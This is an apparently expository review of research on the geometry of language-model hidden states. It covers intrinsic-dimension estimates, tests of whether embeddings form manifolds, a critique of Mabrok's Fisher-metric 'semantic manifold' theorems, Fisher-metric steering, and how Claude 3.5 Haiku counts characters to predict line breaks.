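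Schulte and Rügamer argue that a true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, as the Gride estimates did in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The layers are Lipschitz functions, which means they can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can bend or flatten a line but can't turn it into a plane, so it can lower the dimension but not raise it. The argument also holds if the states lie on several separate manifolds, because it applies to each of them.

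This argument has a gap when applied to language models. The theorem covers the states at all positions together, whereas these studies measure only the last position, and attention can bring in variation from earlier positions. In one of Osman and colleagues' experiments, all 10,000 passages end in the same noun, so the last position starts from the same vector and the later spread comes entirely from context. The dimension at one position can therefore grow without contradicting the theorem. But the exact dimension is still zero at every layer, so the estimates must describe something other than exact dimension.

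Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension estimates describe how evenly the variance is distributed across directions. The von Neumann entropy, a separate measure of this evenness, also rose in early layers and fell in later ones. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derived a new measure by applying the two-neighbour method to a Gaussian cloud with a different spread in each direction. It decreased through the layers of BERT-base and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, as the theorem requires of a true dimension. However, the decrease alone doesn't show that the measure is accurate, and its derivation assumes a Gaussian cloud, which has no curvature.

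The peak seems to be real, because Osman and colleagues found it both when the neighbours were states of the same word and when they were states of different words. A second, sharper peak in the late layers was an artefact of neighbours switching between these two kinds. Mabrok's reported intrinsic dimensions, and studies that take low dimension as a sign of good reasoning, need the same checks on sample, scale and vocabulary.

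### Vector length

Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this a possible reason for the rising dimension estimates. Greater length alone can't raise them, because doubling every distance leaves the ratios unchanged. The estimates rise when near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts, which brings the ratios closer to 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 1.2$, their ratio is 1.2, which on its own corresponds to a dimension of 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances reduces the ratio to 1.1, which corresponds to 10.5. Schulte and Rügamer observed near and far distances growing by similar amounts in the early layers.

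PCA is much more sensitive to length, because variance grows with the square of distance. Suppose 99 of every 100 states have length 1 and point in random directions, and the other has length 50 and always points the same way. The first principal component then accounts for about 96% of the variance but only separates the long states from the short ones. This matters in practice because the first token of a text often has a far longer hidden state than the others.

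Length can dominate even without such outliers if the states all point in similar directions, because differences in length then fall along one line. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine similarity between states from different texts was around 0.8, versus around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral. A smooth arc in a PCA plot may therefore mostly reflect length. Many models, including Llama, rescale the state before each attention and feed-forward block, so these blocks respond mainly to its direction. A simple check is to divide every state by its length and see whether the arc remains.

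### Irregular points among the token embeddings

Robinson and colleagues built a test that can be run on real models and applied it to the input embeddings, the table of starting vectors for tokens. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within distance $r$ of a given token grows in proportion to $r^d$, as long as $r$ is well below the reach. A log-log plot of this number against $r$ should therefore follow a straight line of slope $d$. Around the token "#" in GPT2, for example, the slope is about 53. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

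They also tested a looser hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. A long, narrow strip of paper is two-dimensional up close but nearly a line at scales larger than its width, so the slope may drop as $r$ increases. If the slope rises instead, the test rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis too.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle | Median dimension at smaller and larger radii |
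|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 and 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 and 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 and 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 and 5 |

Chance may account for some of the rejections. If the p-value threshold of 0.001 applies to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT2 and Pythia6.9B and about 32 in each of the other two models. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, but not whether this covers all the tokens. The best evidence is the smallest p-value in each model, which ranges from about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$. These p-values would remain significant at the 1% level after a correction for testing every token, and a single irregular token is enough to rule out a manifold with the assumed reach.

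The assumed reach is a weak point because Robinson and colleagues chose it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A rejection may mean that the surface has a corner or changes dimension at that token, or only that it curves more tightly than they assumed. Some smooth manifold passes through any finite set of points, including all 50,257 GPT2 tokens. Robinson and colleagues also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much from token to token for a single manifold. In GPT2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531, though estimates from so few neighbours are noisy.

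Even if the result is right, it concerns the input embeddings, not the hidden states in later layers. Some of the irregular tokens have several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "monitor" and "affect", which can be nouns or verbs. Each of these tokens has the same input vector in every context, but later layers can give the noun and the verb different states, so an irregularity caused by ambiguity could disappear.

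Robinson and colleagues partly answer this with a theorem about when irregularities carry through to a model's output. It requires $m > 2wd/\ell$ and $m \le w$, where $w$ is the length of the context, $m$ is the number of output tokens collected, $d$ is the dimension of a manifold that contains the embeddings, and $\ell$ is the number of coordinates in each vector. For Mistral7B, with $w = \ell = 4{,}096$ and $d = 48$, 97 output tokens are enough. With the small-radius dimensions, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B meet the conditions but GPT2 and Llemma7B don't. The theorem holds for "generic" transformers, so a trained model could be an exception. It also concerns a series of outputs, so it doesn't establish that the states at any particular layer fail to form a manifold.

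### Several pieces instead of one surface

Osman and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a state's closest neighbours belonged to the same word. In the final layers, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above chance. The estimated dimension also rose when the neighbourhood grew beyond a single word. One would expect both results if the states form many small, fairly low-dimensional clouds whose centres are scattered in many more directions. But the clouds could also be dense patches of one continuous surface, if the samples missed the sparser regions between them.

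A union of manifolds can have separate pieces with different dimensions, such as a loop for one concept and a sheet for another. A single dimension for the whole set is then misleading, because the formal dimension of a union is that of its highest-dimensional piece. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence for such unions in image datasets, where the estimated dimension varies between image classes.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a model of this kind to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes a state $x$ in region $k$ as

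$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, $W_k$ holds ten directions in which states in that region vary, $z$ gives the position along those directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training on 100 million hidden states finds the centres and directions for 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Because Shafran and colleagues fix the number of regions and directions in advance, their model can fit badly, unlike Ma and Shi's union of pieces.

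Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered a broad theme, such as films, with directions that separated the genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. In most settings, moving a hidden state towards the centre of a region steered the output better than using features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method that breaks states down into fixed directions. In tests of how well methods locate the part of a state that carries a given variable, the regions beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks and often came close to DAS.

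These results show that regions are a useful way to divide up hidden states, but they don't establish whether the states form one surface or many. Thousands of flat regions can approximate a single curved manifold, just as many short straight segments can approximate a circle. Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions tend to have related meanings and together cover broader concepts, as they would on a continuous surface. They chose ten dimensions for every region as a compromise between capturing the variation and keeping the training manageable, so ten is not a measurement of intrinsic dimension.

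## A mathematical theory of the semantic manifold

Mabrok's version of the semantic manifold has an explicit hypothesis, a measure of distance and two theorems, all of which Zhang's version lacks. The hypothesis is that all the states a layer can produce lie on one smooth manifold, whose dimension $k$ is far below the ambient dimension. Mabrok also requires each manifold to be connected (in one piece) and compact (roughly, limited in extent and with no missing points). The manifold at layer 0 must contain the starting vectors of all tokens.

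Robinson and colleagues' test on token embeddings is evidence against the condition on layer 0. Mabrok acknowledges their result and concentrates on later layers.

Taken literally, the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy, since a long closed curve through a layer's finitely many states meets every condition with $k = 1$. Many manifolds contain the same states, and the choice among them affects the theorems because the theorems refer to the manifold's volume.

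### Distance based on next-token probabilities

Mabrok measures the distance between two states by how much the next-token probabilities change on the way from one to the other. Let $h$ be a state from the last layer, after normalization, and let $w_t$ be the row of the unembedding matrix $W$ for token $t$. The token's score is $w_t \cdot h$, plus a constant in some models, so

$$\log p_t = w_t \cdot h - \log \sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}, \qquad \nabla_h \log p_t = w_t - \bar w, \qquad \bar w = \sum_u p_u w_u$$

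The Fisher information matrix averages the product of this gradient with itself over the possible next tokens:

$$G(h) = \sum_t p_t (w_t - \bar w)(w_t - \bar w)^\top = W^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W$$

$G$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. A small step $\delta$ has squared length $\delta^\top G\, \delta$. Half of this is approximately the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old next-token distribution to the new one, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The distance between two states that are far apart is the length of the shortest path between them on the manifold, found by adding up the lengths of the small steps along it.

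With only two tokens, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the average vector is $\bar w = p w_1 + (1-p) w_2$. Then $w_1 - \bar w = (1-p)(w_1 - w_2)$ and $w_2 - \bar w = -p(w_1 - w_2)$, and the sum becomes

$$G = \left[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\right](w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top = p(1-p)(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. A step that raises the first token's score by 0.1 relative to the second therefore has length 0.05 at $p = 0.5$, but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The lengths of such steps add up to 1.37 between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$. The distance from $p = 0.99$ to $p = 1$ is only 0.20, although the difference in scores grows from 4.6 to infinity.

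Steps at right angles to $w_1 - w_2$ have no length, because they leave both probabilities unchanged. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so $G$ can give every direction some length, but most directions have almost none when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. Mabrok has to assume that every direction along the manifold has positive length, and lists confident predictions among the cases where the framework may fail. As a remedy, Mabrok suggests adding a small multiple of ordinary distance.

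*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) had already defined the Fisher metric on hidden states and noted that some directions can have zero length, although Mabrok believes this use of the metric is new.

### Equal predictions, different continuations

If two last-layer states give the same next-token distribution, their scores differ by the same constant for every token. The same is true of any two points on the straight line between them, so the probabilities don't change along the line and its length is zero. If the line lies within the manifold, the distance between the two states is therefore zero.

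A model could assign 99% probability to "Paris" both after "The capital of France is" and after "Helen left Sparta with". The two last-layer states would then be very close under the Fisher metric, but the texts would probably continue differently after "Paris". The model uses the last-layer state only to predict the next token. Any information it has computed about later text must be in the states at earlier layers, which later positions can access through attention. A metric on the last layer therefore misses any part of reasoning that doesn't affect the next token.

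The chain rule extends the metric to earlier layers. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the last-layer state with respect to an earlier one, the earlier layer's metric is $J^\top G J$. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes to hidden states in 11 models and compared the measured change in output with the change this formula predicts. The median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. *FishBack* (2026) reports that the metric in GPT-2 Small is very uneven. In layers 3 to 11, its median effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, was 2% to 17% of the ambient dimension.

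The formula is less accurate for larger changes. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, carried the metric all the way back to the input vectors of 200 messages to a bank's chatbot. They made 50 versions of each message by replacing one token, then checked whether the distance between two versions predicted how much the next-token distribution differed. The average rank correlations were:

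| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary straight-line distance | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one of the two messages | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher metric added up along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The high values in the last row are good evidence that the calculus works over longer distances. They aren't an independent discovery about meaning, because the metric comes from the same output probabilities it predicts. The low values in the middle row show that the metric changes a lot between two messages that differ by one token.

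Even when carried back to earlier layers, the metric measures only the effect on one next-token distribution, so it can still miss effects on later text. For a nine-token message in Qwen3-0.6B, the input vectors have 9,216 coordinates in total, and the metric assigns zero length to at least 8,192 independent directions. Some of these directions may matter for what the model writes later.

### Token regions and the expressibility gap

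The last layer's manifold divides into regions according to which token has the highest score. Mabrok calls these Voronoi regions, which would mean that each region contains the states closest to one token's unembedding vector. The term is accurate if the unembedding vectors all have the same length and the scores have no added constants. Otherwise, the token with the nearest vector may not have the highest score. For example, with unembedding vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, a state at $(1, 0)$ gives scores of 1 and 2, so the model chooses the second token.

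The margin $m(h)$ is the highest score minus the second highest. It is zero on the boundary between two regions. At a margin of 0.5, the top token is about 1.65 times as probable as the runner-up. The expressibility gap $\eta(\varepsilon)$ is the fraction of the manifold's volume where the margin is below $\varepsilon$. In the two-token example, the line from certainty in one token to certainty in the other has length $\pi$, and the stretch with a margin below 0.5 has length 0.495, so $\eta(0.5)$ is about 16%.

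The first of the two theorems states that the gap grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = \frac{A}{\lambda \,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M)}\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

Here $A$ is the total area of the boundaries and $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M)$ is the volume of the manifold. The theorem assumes that the manifold is compact and has at least two dimensions, and that the boundaries consist of finitely many smooth pieces with bounded curvature. It also assumes the margin rises at a rate of at least $\lambda > 0$ near every boundary.

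The coefficient is wrong for two reasons. The proof treats $\lambda$ as the actual rate everywhere, although it is only a lower bound, and it counts the strip on only one side of each boundary. In the two-token example, the boundary is a single point, which counts as 1, and the margin rises there at a rate of 2. The formula then gives a length of $0.5/2 = 0.25$ for the stretch with a margin below 0.5, about half of the true 0.495. The same factor of two is missing in higher dimensions. A corrected coefficient would be twice the integral of one over the actual rate across the boundaries, divided by the volume. The growth is still linear, which is what Mabrok tests.

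### How many tokens would be enough

The other theorem concerns distortion, the average squared distance from a state to the nearest token vector. Covering the Earth with weather stations is a similar problem in two dimensions. Doubling the number of stations halves the area that each one serves, and so halves the average squared distance to the nearest station. In $k$ dimensions, a region's radius shrinks only with the $k$-th root of its volume, which gives

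$$D \ge c_k\, \nu_{\min} \left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M)}{N}\right)^{2/k}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $c_k$ depends only on the dimension, and $\nu_{\min}$ is the lowest density of states anywhere on the manifold. The theorem requires this density to be above zero, so no part of the manifold can be empty. It also requires the token vectors to lie on the last layer's manifold, whereas the hypothesis places them only on the manifold for layer 0. The proof actually arrives at an extra factor of $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M)$, which Mabrok absorbs into the constant. That is legitimate if $\nu_{\min}$ measures density relative to an even spread, but not if it is density per unit of volume, as the theorem states. The volume of a curved region is also only approximately that of a flat ball, so the constant is reliable only when the regions are small.

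None of this changes the dependence on $N$. Halving the bound requires multiplying the vocabulary by $2^{k/2}$. At $k = 50$ that factor is $2^{25}$, or about 33 million. GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, would need about 1.7 trillion.

Mabrok's own estimates of the dimension are much lower than 50. For the last layer, they range from 11.2 to 17.4, which makes the factor about 50 to 400. The theorem also covers only a single token, while people and models express themselves in sequences. Adding two tokens to a message multiplies the number of possible messages by about 2.5 billion. The bound therefore only weakly supports Mabrok's conclusion that language is a lossy compression of a continuous conceptual space.

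### Measurements on six models

Mabrok ran six models on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 hidden states per layer. The table gives the highest two-neighbour estimate of dimension at any layer after layer 0, and the slope of a log-log plot of the gap against $\varepsilon$. The theorem predicts a slope of 1.

| Model | Ambient dimension | Peak estimated dimension | Share of ambient | Slope | Positions with margin below 0.5 |
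|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 1.117 | 51% |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% | 0.929 | 47% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% | 1.030 | 49% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% | 0.946 | 43% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% | 0.873 | 40% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% | 1.021 | 45% |

The paper's most interesting result is that the peak dimension hardly changes while the ambient dimension nearly triples. But the sample was small for a set of about 20 dimensions and mixed many different words, and both can distort such estimates. The estimates also don't show that the states form a single piece.

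Mabrok measured curvature by fitting a flat space to each state's nearest neighbours and recording how much of their variance it missed. The missed share was of the order of $10^{-5}$ and fairly stable across layers. Such a small share suggests that the manifold is nearly flat at that scale only if each neighbourhood contains many more points than the flat space has dimensions, since 21 points, for example, always fit exactly into a flat space of 20 dimensions. Mabrok reports neither the number of neighbours nor the number of dimensions. A second measure, of how fast the flat space tilts from one state to the next, also stayed within limits. Mabrok takes this as confirming the theorem's condition on curvature, but that condition is about the boundaries between token regions, and the experiment measured the manifold itself.

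None of these experiments computes the Fisher metric. The curvature estimates use ordinary distances, which the model's behaviour doesn't determine. Picozzi points out that one can stretch a model's hidden states along some directions and compensate in the next computation without changing the outputs. Two models that behave identically could therefore have different measured curvatures.

### Linear scaling without a manifold

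Mabrok regards the slopes as the first empirical confirmation of a proved geometric theorem about language models' representations. The fits are good, with $R^2$ above 0.985 in all six models. But the measured quantity isn't volume. It is the share of positions in the text at which the margin is below $\varepsilon$. If the margins have a probability density $f$ that is continuous and positive at zero, then

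$$P(m < \varepsilon) = \int_0^\varepsilon f(x)\,dx \approx f(0)\,\varepsilon$$

so the slope approaches 1 whether or not there is a manifold. For example, suppose there is no model at all, and a computer draws each token's score independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The margin between the top two scores then has the same exponential distribution, so $P(m < \varepsilon) = 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. That is 0.00995 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.0952 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a slope of 0.98. This is closer to 1 than the slope for any of the six models.

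A slope near 1 rules out some possibilities, such as training that keeps nearly all states away from ties, but shows little else. The theorem predicts a slope of 1 for every model, and differences in efficiency would appear in the coefficient instead. OPT-1.3B's lower slope therefore doesn't support Mabrok's interpretation that its token regions are more efficient than GPT-2's.

Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with 256,577 text positions. The model's low-precision arithmetic had reduced the margins to 223 distinct values. After recalculating the scores at higher precision, Brett found a slope of 0.912 and an $R^2$ of 0.9997. Brett then widened the margins through further training. In eight of the nine resulting models, $R^2$ stayed at 0.9994 or higher. In the ninth,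 $R^2$ was still 0.988, even though 39,108 correct predictions had become wrong and only 16,719 wrong ones had become correct. Brett interprets this persistence as a sign of stable geometric structure, but a simpler explanation is that almost any set of margins passes the test.

### The map from one layer to the next

Mabrok describes how the manifold changes through the network with a map $F(h) = h + \Delta(h)$, which takes a state at one layer to the state at the next. Mabrok stipulates in the definition that this map is a diffeomorphism, meaning it is smooth and has a smooth inverse.

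Because of attention, the next state also depends on the states at earlier positions. In "river bank" and "savings bank", if each word is one token, the second token starts from the same vector, but its state after the first layer differs. A function of one state can't map the same point to two different points. Treating the states at all positions as a single point in a much larger space could repair the definition, but the manifold in the hypothesis contains the states of individual positions.

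Assuming an inverse also means that every layer's manifold has the same dimension. But estimates of the dimension rise and then fall across layers, although they may not track the true dimension.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions about the architecture and training, two different prompts give different final states at the last token with probability 1. This result concerns the map from whole prompts to states, so it doesn't imply that a layer is an invertible function of one token's state.

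The two theorems don't depend on the layer maps. If the hypothesis and the regularity conditions hold at the last layer, the volume near ties grows linearly and a finite vocabulary can't bring the distortion to zero. Both results concern the division of any smooth space into regions, so they would also apply to a network that had learned nothing. The part of the theory that bears on reasoning is the account of computation as a flow from manifold to manifold, which does depend on the layer maps.

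### Using the metric without the hypothesis

The Fisher metric is well defined on the whole space of last-layer states, whether or not the states lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from the same matrix $G$ and use it to change a model's output. They describe each state by its ordinary coordinates $h$ and by its dual coordinates, the average unembedding vector $\bar w$ from the derivation above. A small step $\delta$ in $h$ changes $\bar w$ by about $G\delta$.

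A straight line in hidden-state coordinates is usually curved in dual coordinates, and vice versa. Suppose that one context gives "Paris" 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and another swaps the figures for the two cities. Halfway along the straight line between the hidden states, each token's score is the average of its two original scores, so its probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two original probabilities. That gives 24% for each city and 52% for "the". Halfway in dual coordinates, if the three unembedding vectors don't lie on one line, each probability is the plain average, which gives 40.5% for each city and 19% for "the". The ordinary midpoint favours tokens that are plausible in both contexts, while the dual midpoint also keeps tokens that are plausible in only one. Park and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-3-4B. A real vocabulary has more tokens than the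 hidden states have dimensions, so the dual midpoint averages the two contexts' mean unembedding vectors but not necessarily each token's probability.

The difference matters for steering. A linear probe $\beta$ estimates the probability of a concept, such as "female" as opposed to "male", from $\beta \cdot h$. The usual method adds a multiple of $\beta$ to $h$, whereas dual steering adds it to $\bar w$. To see why, suppose we want the probe to read some value $c$ while the next-token distribution changes as little as possible, as measured by the KL divergence from the original distribution. The gradient of this divergence with respect to $h$ is $\bar w(h) - \bar w(h_0)$, where $h_0$ is the original state. At the minimum under the constraint $\beta \cdot h = c$, the gradient must be a multiple of $\beta$, so

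$$\bar w(h) = \bar w(h_0) + t\beta$$

After "He is my", an ideal change from male to female would move the probability of "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Park and colleagues prove that dual steering preserves the probabilities of unrelated options as well as possible, assuming that the probe fully determines the probability of the concept and that the distribution separates into the concept and everything else.

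Each small step requires solving $G\delta = \beta$, which has no solution if $\beta$ points in a direction of zero length, as often happens. For example, if the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", $G$ contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $G$, much like Mabrok's remedy.

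They compared both kinds of steering on Gemma-3-4B, with changes such as English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with captions. Both methods produced the target concept, but dual steering disturbed unrelated options less. When they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the top image partway through ordinary steering showed a cat and a dog together, while dual steering moved probability directly from images of cats to matching images of dogs. Ordinary steering sometimes did well too, particularly when the direction was the difference between the average states for the two values of the concept.

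Park and colleagues also found that the concept's probability varied among states with the same probe value, so their theorem's assumption about the probe doesn't strictly hold. Because they changed only the state that feeds directly into the softmax, their experiments test how to change a prediction with few side effects but don't show how the earlier layers produced it.

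## How a model counts characters to break lines

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. The study follows a prediction from the first layers to the output, which Park and colleagues' steering experiments did not do.

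In one prompt, the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The text has a width of 50 characters. The obvious next word is "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the line should break first. The model gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

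A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only tokens, with no information about their lengths, and has to infer the line width from earlier lines. One of these has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. The model therefore can't tell from this line whether 51 characters would fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines evidence from several lines, but it predicted newlines well by the third line at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

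### Adding up token lengths

If each word and the space before it form one token, and the comma is a separate token, the eight tokens on the line have 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters, for a total of 42.

Attention can add these lengths because its output is a weighted sum. In a simplified version that Gurnee and colleagues describe, a head gives the same small weight, say 0.05, to each token since the last newline, and the rest of its attention to the newline, which contributes nothing. If each token contributes a vector along a fixed direction, proportional to the token's length, the output at "called" is 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 units along that direction. This works for lines of up to 20 tokens, because the weights have to add up to 1.

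The real heads estimate the count more crudely. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output then indicates a count of 5 to 20. Once its attention has moved entirely to recent tokens, it defaults to about 40 and adjusts up if those tokens are long or down if they are short. Other heads switch at different points, so summing the heads' outputs gives a finer estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

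### Packing 150 counts into six dimensions

A linear probe on the hidden states after the first two layers does even better, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, applied PCA to the averages, and found a twisting curve, similar to a helix. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance, though the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. A linear probe can still work on such a curve if the counts are in order along one straight direction.

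The advantage of a curve is that it keeps neighbouring counts farther apart. Hidden states are noisy, so the model can tell 42 from 43 only if their vectors differ by enough. Suppose that no vector can be longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, 150 evenly spaced counts are 0.013 apart. Longer vectors would make more room, but the model's rescaling step removes differences in length. Around a circle of radius 1, the counts are 0.042 apart. Six dimensions have room for three circles that turn at different speeds:

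$$v(c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\left(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \cos 3\theta, \sin 3\theta\right), \qquad \theta = 2.4^\circ \times c$$

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbouring counts are now 0.090 apart, almost seven times as far as on the line. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would put them even farther apart, but that takes 150 dimensions.

This formula is a simple case of a construction that Gurnee and colleagues build from Fourier series. It only approximates Claude's curve. Unlike that curve, it places 150 next to 1 and separates large counts as sharply as small ones. However, waves of this kind capture at most 10% less of the real curve's variance than the same number of principal components.

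The formula also reproduces ringing, a pattern in which the similarity between Claude's count vectors falls, rebounds and falls again as the counts get further apart. In the formula, the cosine similarity of two counts that differ by $d$ is the average of $\cos 2.4^\circ d$, $\cos 4.8^\circ d$ and $\cos 7.2^\circ d$. It starts at 1, falls to −0.44 at a difference of 31, rises to 0 at 50, and drops to −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern from a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its near neighbours and repels the rest.

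They call this kind of shape optimal, which is correct if the aim is to approximate, in a few dimensions, a set of vectors that are similar only to their near neighbours. That doesn't show that training produced the curve for this reason. Whenever similarity depends only on the difference between two counts, the representation is a sum of waves, so ringing alone is weak evidence about how a model uses the curve.

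### Sparse features along the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the count using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Its dictionary holds 10 million directions, called features, and ten of them respond smoothly to the character count. Each is active over one range of counts, and the ranges overlap and get wider as the count increases. At the word "called", two of these features are active, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65.

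As a line gets longer, one feature weakens while the next strengthens, so the reconstructed state moves from the first feature's direction towards the second's. The features therefore tile the curve, each covering a short stretch of it. Two or three features are active at a time, and the ten together closely reproduce all 150 averages, apart from slight kinks near the features' own directions. Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges, which suggests that the tiling is not specific to one dictionary.

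The tiling is messier for other concepts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as years, colours and weekdays. The features again covered short stretches, but many were redundant, and reconstructing a curve took far more features than the number of dimensions it occupies. For years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Examining a single feature would not reveal the curve. The two studies used different models, layers and concepts, so it isn't clear why the character count is tidier.

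### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width of each line on a second curve, at the newline that ends the line. To compute the room left at "called", it has to compare the character count there with the width stored at an earlier newline. An attention head can do this because its score is the dot product of two transformed states, one from each position.

Before the transformation, the vectors for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found several "boundary heads" whose matrices align the two curves, with similarities of almost 1. In the first head they describe, each count aligns with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

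With the three-circle formula, one fixed matrix can do this at every width, because adding 8 to the count always turns the circles by 19.2°, 38.4° and 57.6°. A head that applies these rotations to the count gets its highest score when 8 characters remain, whether the line has 42 of 50 characters or 92 of 100. If the count and the width were each a single number, the score would be proportional to their product. At a width of 50, the product keeps rising with the count, from 2,100 after 42 characters to 2,500 after 50 and beyond, so it has no peak near the end of the line.

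A single boundary head can't always distinguish between different numbers of remaining characters, because its score can be the same on both sides of its peak. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model separates these cases by summing the outputs of three such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. The summed outputs form a curve in a plane that holds 92% of the variance for characters remaining.

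This argument for curves applies to comparisons made through attention scores. If both numbers are already in the same hidden state, a linear operation can subtract one from the other, so a straight direction can be enough. Hindupur and colleagues found this for number comparison in Qwen.

### Checking whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the network, the hidden state contains both the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, along paths that curve only moderately, so they work much like the two axes of a graph. With 8 characters remaining, "aluminum", which needs 9, is at (8, 9), and "tin", which needs 4, is at (8, 4). The diagonal separates words that fit from words that don't. If both quantities moved the state the same way along one direction, a 9-character word with 8 characters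 remaining would land at the same point as an 8-character word with 9 remaining, although only the second fits.

Gurnee and colleagues took a flat boundary from the average states and tested it on individual states from real text. The boundary had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranks a random position where the line should break above a random position where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

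The model doesn't appear to check whether every possible next word fits on the line. If it moved the probability of all overlong words to the newline, the other probabilities would keep the proportions they have in the same text without line breaks, but the two distributions are quite different. The account doesn't explain how the model handles words of several tokens.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the hidden state's component in that subspace at one early layer, and did the same with a random subspace of equal dimension as a baseline. Removing the count subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

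They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average state for count $c$, the patch is

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

With $c = 30$, for example, 20 characters would remain and "aluminum" would fit. The researchers applied the patch at three adjacent early layers, with a matching change at the token before "called". Changing only the part of the state inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the line-break prediction. A similar experiment on the plane for characters remaining also changed the prediction.

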